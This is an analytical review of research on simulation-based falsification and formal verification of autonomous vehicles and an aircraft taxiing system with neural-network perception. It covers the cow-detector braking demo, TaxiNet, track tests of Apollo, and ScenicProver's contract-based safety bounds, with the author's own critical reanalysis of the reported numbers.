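The journal version adds a demonstration in a driving simulator from Udacity, an online education company. The car follows a fixed route and brakes to a stop when a neural network detects a cow on the road. Dreossi and colleagues built the network themselves, with eight layers and an input size of 128 by 128 pixels. They trained it on 800 road images and validated it on another 200, where it reached an accuracy of 0.95, or about ten mistakes.

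The analyzer again searches three numbers, this time the cow's sideways position within 4 metres of the centre, the direction it faces and the strength of red in the picture. With both a Halton sequence and a grid, Dreossi and colleagues found a cluster of pictures the network misclassified, and with the Halton sequence they also found an isolated one. They then ran the simulator with misclassified pictures, and the car hit the cow in "most" cases. They do not say how many runs they made or how many ended in a collision.

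This demonstration left out the perfect-classifier and always-wrong models, but they would have added little because braking depends on the network alone. With no radar as a backup, a car that never detects the cow will hit it whenever the cow is in its path, so the high share of collisions is unsurprising. Still, the demonstration shows that the car can fail for a whole group of cow positions and colours even when the network is 95% accurate.

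As written, the requirement that the distance between the positions of the car and the cow always be greater than zero is too weak to rule out collisions. A distance is never negative, so the robustness cannot fall below zero, and the formula fails only if the two positions coincide exactly. The car can hit the cow before that because both have a length and a width. Requiring a minimum gap, like the 2 metres in the 2018 paper, avoids the problem.

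### Retraining on the mistakes

In the talk abstract *Systematic Analysis, Testing, and Improvement of CPSML* (cyber-physical systems with machine learning), Dreossi describes adding misclassified pictures to a network's training set to improve its accuracy. An engineer might try this with the misclassified pictures the analyzer finds, but higher accuracy does not guarantee that the car stops.

In 2018 Dreossi and colleagues tested this with the cow detector. They added misclassified pictures to the original training set and trained two new versions, each with a different loss function, for 20 epochs, or passes through the data. Both versions reached about 92% accuracy on the validation set. With either one, the car still hit the obstacle when the researchers placed it in a configuration that had fooled the original network. The new networks detected the obstacle earlier, so the car hit it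 at a lower speed, although the paper gives no speeds.

The result may reflect the size of the experiment more than the value of retraining. The paper describes the added pictures as the test images that the original network had misclassified. At 95% accuracy on 200 images, there would be about ten of them. The accuracies it reports on this set, such as 0.11, 0.67 and 0.89, match one, six and eight correct answers out of nine. If the set was that small, the researchers added about nine pictures to a training set of 800, which was unlikely to fix the network.

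A related experiment changed the loss so that training would concentrate on confident mistakes. For each picture, the hinge loss is

max(0, k + confidence in the wrong label − confidence in the right label)

With k = −0.1, a network that gives an image of a cow a 48% probability of "cow" and 52% of "not cow" gets no penalty, because −0.1 + 0.52 − 0.48 is below zero. If the probabilities are 10% and 90%, the penalty is 0.7.

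| k | Accuracy on the original test set | Accuracy on the misclassified pictures |
|---|---|---|
| −0.05 | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| −0.25 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

Dreossi and colleagues conclude that penalising confident mistakes improves accuracy on the misclassified pictures but lowers it on the original test set, and they call the result very preliminary. These networks may, however, have learned almost nothing. The paper also reports a log-loss between 0.68 and 0.70 for all three networks on both sets, and a network that gives each label 50% for every picture would score 0.69. The hinge loss allows this because an undecided answer incurs no loss when k is negative. A network so close to guessing can get eight of nine difficult pictures right by slightly favouring one label.

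## Later cases in aircraft taxiing and partly proved braking

In 2019 Seshia's group at Berkeley released VerifAI, a toolkit for testing and improving systems with machine-learning components (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019, *VERIFAI*). Like the 2017 method, it applies the requirement to the whole vehicle and searches a semantic feature space instead of pixels. But it treats the simulator, with the network running inside it, as one black box instead of splitting the system as the earlier method did, and it scores a complete drive for every scene it tries.

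Users describe the scenes in Scenic, a programming language whose programs define probability distributions over them. A short program can put one car on the centre line of a lane and another 5 to 8 metres behind it, and each sample gives a different arrangement. VerifAI can draw samples at random, draw them from a Halton sequence, or use the scores of earlier runs to concentrate on scenes like those that came close to a violation.

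The network labels every frame of every drive, so the search uses the mixture of right and wrong labels that the network actually produces. It therefore doesn't depend on the assumption that constant error is the worst case. However, every sample requires a full simulation.

In one test, a car had to change lanes to get past a broken-down vehicle and some traffic cones. When the vehicle was orange, the network missed the cones in front of it, so the car changed lanes too late and hit the vehicle.

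Researchers at Toyota and Arizona State University built a similar tool, Sim-ATAV, at about the same time. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) contrasts it with the 2017 method, which first looks for errors on still images and then simulates the drive. Sim-ATAV simulates the drive every time and uses the result to choose the next scene.

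Tuncali and colleagues simulate a street with parked cars and a pedestrian who steps out and then turns back. The scene has 16 settings, including the colours of the cars and the pedestrian's speed. Even if each continuous setting takes only four values, there are about 31 billion combinations. They start with 47 scenes that together contain every possible pair of values, then run another 153 simulations, adjusting the continuous settings of the most promising scenes. Over 20 trials, this found near misses and low-speed collisions more reliably than random sampling with the same number of simulations. They did not run the 2017 method on the same street, so the experiment does not show which approach needs fewer simulations.

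*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) presents an extended version that adds radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. This version also accepts requirements for single sensors, so an engineer can search for drives in which a sensor failure leads to a collision. The 2017 method has the same goal, but the extended version uses a single search over complete drives.

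### An aircraft that steers by camera

VerifAI's most detailed published test is on TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a runway while it taxis. A forward-facing camera on the right wing takes pictures, from which a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A handwritten controller then steers accordingly. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues ran the complete system in the flight simulator X-Plane for *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020). Boeing did not tell the Berkeley researchers which pictures it had used for training, so they could not look for known gaps in the training data.

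Boeing's requirement is that the aircraft stays within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Many test runs start further away than that, so Fremont and colleagues use a weaker version. Within 10 seconds, the aircraft must come within 1.5 metres and then stay there until the run ends at 30 seconds. The robustness is

ρ = max over t′ from 0 to 10 of min over t from t′ to 30 of (1.5 − offset at time t)

where the offset is the distance from the centreline in metres. Starting the minimum later can only raise it, so the maximum is always at t′ = 10. The score is therefore the smallest margin during the last 20 seconds.

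The search varies six parameters:

- position across the runway, up to 8 metres either side of the centreline
- position along the runway, up to 2,000 metres from the start
- heading, up to 30 degrees off
- cloud type, from clear to stormy
- amount of rain
- time of day, from 6 am to 6 pm

Fremont and colleagues simulated more than 4,000 random runs. The aircraft met the weaker requirement in 55.2% of them and left the runway in 9.1%. Failures were so common that random sampling found them without a guided search. The percentages depend on the chosen starting conditions, and an aircraft that normally starts close to the centreline and points straight ahead would probably fail less often.

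Plotting the scores against each parameter revealed several weaknesses. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also failed when it started between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres along the runway, where another runway crosses and hides the centreline and edge markings. The median score there fell as low as −32, which corresponds to a distance of 33.5 metres from the centreline.

A third weakness was that TaxiNet, under a clear sky, did very well at noon but badly between 2 and 3 pm, although the runway was still bright. Fremont and colleagues noticed that the aircraft's own shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. They repeated the test with and without the simulator's shadows, keeping the starting position fixed and the sky clear and varying only the time of day. Without shadows, the afternoon fluctuations disappeared. This is good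 evidence that the shadow was a cause, because nothing else differed between the two sets of runs.

To find out whether the network or the controller was at fault, they replaced the network's estimates with the aircraft's true position and heading and repeated the failing runs. All of them met the requirement. This test uses the perfect-classifier model from 2017, but to locate the fault after the search rather than to narrow the search beforehand. An always-wrong model would be harder to build for TaxiNet, because a position estimate can be wrong by any amount in either direction.

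### What retraining fixed

Fremont and colleagues then trained new versions of the network from scratch on pictures generated with their own Scenic programs, using the same number of pictures as the original was trained on.

| Training pictures | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| random sample of all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
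| Halton sample of all conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| extra pictures of the intersection and the runway's first 400 metres | 86% | 0.5% |

The first two new sets removed the dependence on time of day and cloud. The last set improved performance at the intersection, but the aircraft still typically strayed several metres there, and it tracked the centreline less well elsewhere on the runway. Where all the markings are hidden, a single picture may not contain enough information to locate the aircraft, however many similar pictures the network has trained on.

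Adding pictures to an existing training set worked less well. Fremont and colleagues took the network that scored 82%, added 20% more pictures and trained it for another 20 epochs. Pictures of general conditions raised the score to 85%. Pictures from conditions in which the network tended to fail left it at 82%, and pictures of the intersection alone lowered it to 73%.

A likely reason is that the troublesome stretch covers only 150 of the 2,000 metres, or 7.5% of starting positions. A network that improves there but gets slightly worse everywhere else can do worse overall. Differences of a few points could also come from chance in training, since each score comes from a single trained network. But the drop to 73% is large, and it suggests that simply training a network on its own failures can make it worse. The results for the cow detector in the 2018 work had suggested the same, with far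 fewer pictures.

Fremont and colleagues write that a 14% failure rate "is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system" and that Boeing never intended to deploy the prototype.

### From the simulator to a test track

All of these failures happened in simulators. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues checked how many simulated failures recur on a real track. They used a Lincoln sedan running Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source self-driving system, at a test site in Concord, California. LG had built a detailed copy of the site for its driving simulator.

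In the test, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, pauses and walks on. The search varies when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before pausing, and how long they pause. The centre of the car must stay more than 2.5 metres from the centre of the pedestrian. About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs violated this requirement. The researchers chose seven cases and repeated them on the track with a dummy on a motor-driven platform.

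| Result in simulation | Cases | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| safe, but with settings close to unsafe ones | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| safe, with settings far from unsafe ones | 2 | 5 | 0 |

Of the runs based on simulated failures, 62.5% were unsafe on the track, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the runs based on safe simulations, 93.3% stayed safe. The first figure is very uncertain because it comes from only eight runs. Even if the runs were independent, its 95% confidence interval would extend from about 24% to 91%. The simulator was still useful for choosing tests, because unsafe settings were rare in the simulated sample and each track run took 10 to 15 minutes after half a day of preparation by about eight people.

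The simulator was much less reliable at predicting a particular drive. One case had a smallest distance of 5.85 metres in simulation but 1.94 metres in one of its track runs. When Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs again with the settings they had measured, the worst mismatch between real and simulated paths ranged from 5 to 11 metres or seconds, on a measure that counts one metre and one second as equal. They conclude that the simulator cannot yet support guarantees about the real car.

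They also traced the six unsafe track runs to probable causes. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it detected the pedestrian but predicted the wrong path. In the remaining four, its planner kept switching between giving way and going ahead. A search for perception errors alone would have missed most of these failures. The 2017 method also reports inputs that fail with perfect perception, so it could catch some of them, but only if the simulated planner behaves like the real one.

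### Proving part of the braking problem

Vin, Miller and colleagues return to splitting the system in *ScenicProver*, a tool built on Scenic that they introduced in November 2025 and have since revised. They split the system to calculate a minimum probability that it is safe, and they cite the journal version of the 2017 method as earlier work that splits a system to search for failures.

The parts of the system are connected by contracts. A contract states what a component guarantees under certain assumptions. If A is the assumption and G the guarantee, a run satisfies the contract when "A implies G" is true, so a run in which the assumption fails cannot break it. In the main example, a car with automatic emergency braking must always stay more than 5 metres from the car ahead. It measures the distance with three sensors and uses the median, or middle, reading. Vin and colleagues give its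 components these contracts:

- The radar is accurate to 0.1 metres if the car ahead is at least 1.8 metres wide.
- The laser sensor is accurate to 0.1 metres if there is no rain or snow.
- The camera has no contract.
- The controller brakes fully if the measured distance falls below a safety threshold.
- Full braking slows the car by a fixed amount at each time step until it stops.

Vin and colleagues assume that the radar and laser contracts, which represent promises from the manufacturers, hold. They also assume that the braking contract holds with a probability of at least 99%. They prove the controller's contract in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

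If the radar and laser readings are both within 0.1 metres of the true value, the median of the three sensor readings is too, whatever the camera reading, because the median of three numbers never lies outside the range of any two of them. Both sensor assumptions hold in 35% of the simulated conditions, so these need no testing. ScenicProver uses the whole simulation budget on the other 65%.

The 2017 algorithm also discards conditions in which perception errors should be harmless, but it relies on samples and on the unproved assumption about constant error. ScenicProver discards conditions only when it has a proof, although the proof depends on the manufacturers' promises being true.

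Vin and colleagues report that 8 hours of simulation gave a lower bound of 94.59% on the probability that the car keeps its distance, compared with 91.55% for testing without the sensor guarantees. Both bounds hold with 99.8% confidence. They say the split approach took only 15 minutes to beat the 8-hour result of testing without the guarantees.

### Where the improvement comes from

The assurance cases in the paper's appendix show how the two bounds arise:

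| | Without sensor guarantees | With sensor guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with accurate perception | 3,374 of 3,594 | 5,322 of 5,519 |
| Share of runs | 93.88% | 96.43% |
| Lower bound for perception | 92.55% | 95.59% |
| Lower bound for the whole car | 91.55% | 94.59% |

The right-hand column includes 1,876 runs that count as successes without being simulated, because the proof covers their conditions. For the whole car, ScenicProver adds the maximum failure probabilities of perception (4.41%) and the brakes (1%), so the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59% of cases. The two pieces of evidence each have a confidence of 99.9%, which gives a combined confidence of about 99.8% (0.999 × 0.999).

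Vin and colleagues say the 91.55% comes from testing the system as a single unit. But the appendix shows that this test also counts a run as a failure whenever the distance reading is off by more than 0.1 metres, even if the car stops in plenty of time. It also makes the same assumption about the brakes. A true whole-system test would count only the runs in which the car came too close, and might give a higher bound than either figure.

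The difference between the shares in the second row is also surprising. Both columns use the same Scenic program, so the shares would estimate the same probability if the simulated radar and laser met their specifications. Yet they differ by 2.55 percentage points, far more than chance would normally produce. Only about half a point of the 3.04-point improvement comes from the larger number of runs. The simulated sensors may violate their specifications in some of the conditions that the proof covers. A failure rate of about 7.5% in those conditions would explain the gap, but the totals alone aren't enough to confirm this.

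A second example, which the revised version adds, gives a cleaner comparison. A drone flies along a wall in wind and must keep its distance from the wall and the ground. This time the comparison really does test the whole drone. Neither approach found a failure, and in that case the lower bound after n runs with a confidence of 99.9% is simply

0.001^(1/n)

Whole-system testing completed 1,752 runs in 8 hours, which gives a safety rate of at least 99.61%. The split approach simulated 1,738 runs and could count another 1,980 as safe because the proof covered their conditions, which raises the minimum to 99.81%. The upper bound on the failure rate therefore falls from 0.39% to 0.19%, roughly in proportion to the 47% of conditions that still need testing. The example also suggests that proofs are becoming quicker to write. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the car's proofs by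 hand, whereas the AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the drone's in a few minutes and Lean checked them.

Neither example runs a neural network. The car's camera is a short program that adds a small amount of random noise to the true distance. This noise usually changes from one reading to the next, whereas the errors made by the networks in the earlier experiments can persist for many frames. AlexNet missed cars across a whole band of positions, and the aircraft's shadow could cause errors in TaxiNet's estimates. ScenicProver can test a component without looking inside it, so an engineer could replace the camera program with a real network, but the 94.59% figure doesn't measure how the car would then perform.

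### Two papers from September 2026

Recent work has improved both the proof tools and the search. Because the camera lacks a mathematical description, Akinwande and colleagues train a small network to generate the camera image for a given speed and distance, with additional inputs for physical conditions such as lighting. These inputs resemble the brightness setting in the 2017 work, but a proof tool can cover a whole range of values at once instead of sampling it. On colour images of the braking scene, the network scores 0.823 on a standard measure of structural similarity to the original frames, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier generator with about 130 times as many parameters scores 0.489.

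Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues use a language model to choose the inputs for falsification, and they tested how much the names of the signals help. On the requirement that a car stay below a speed of 120, a small model that was given only numbered inputs and scores needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one of ten attempts. When the prompt also included the requirement and names such as "throttle" and "brake", the same model succeeded every time, after 1.4 simulations on average. The benchmark has no camera, but the parameters of a semantic feature space have similarly helpful names, unlike the 1.8 million pixel values of a picture.
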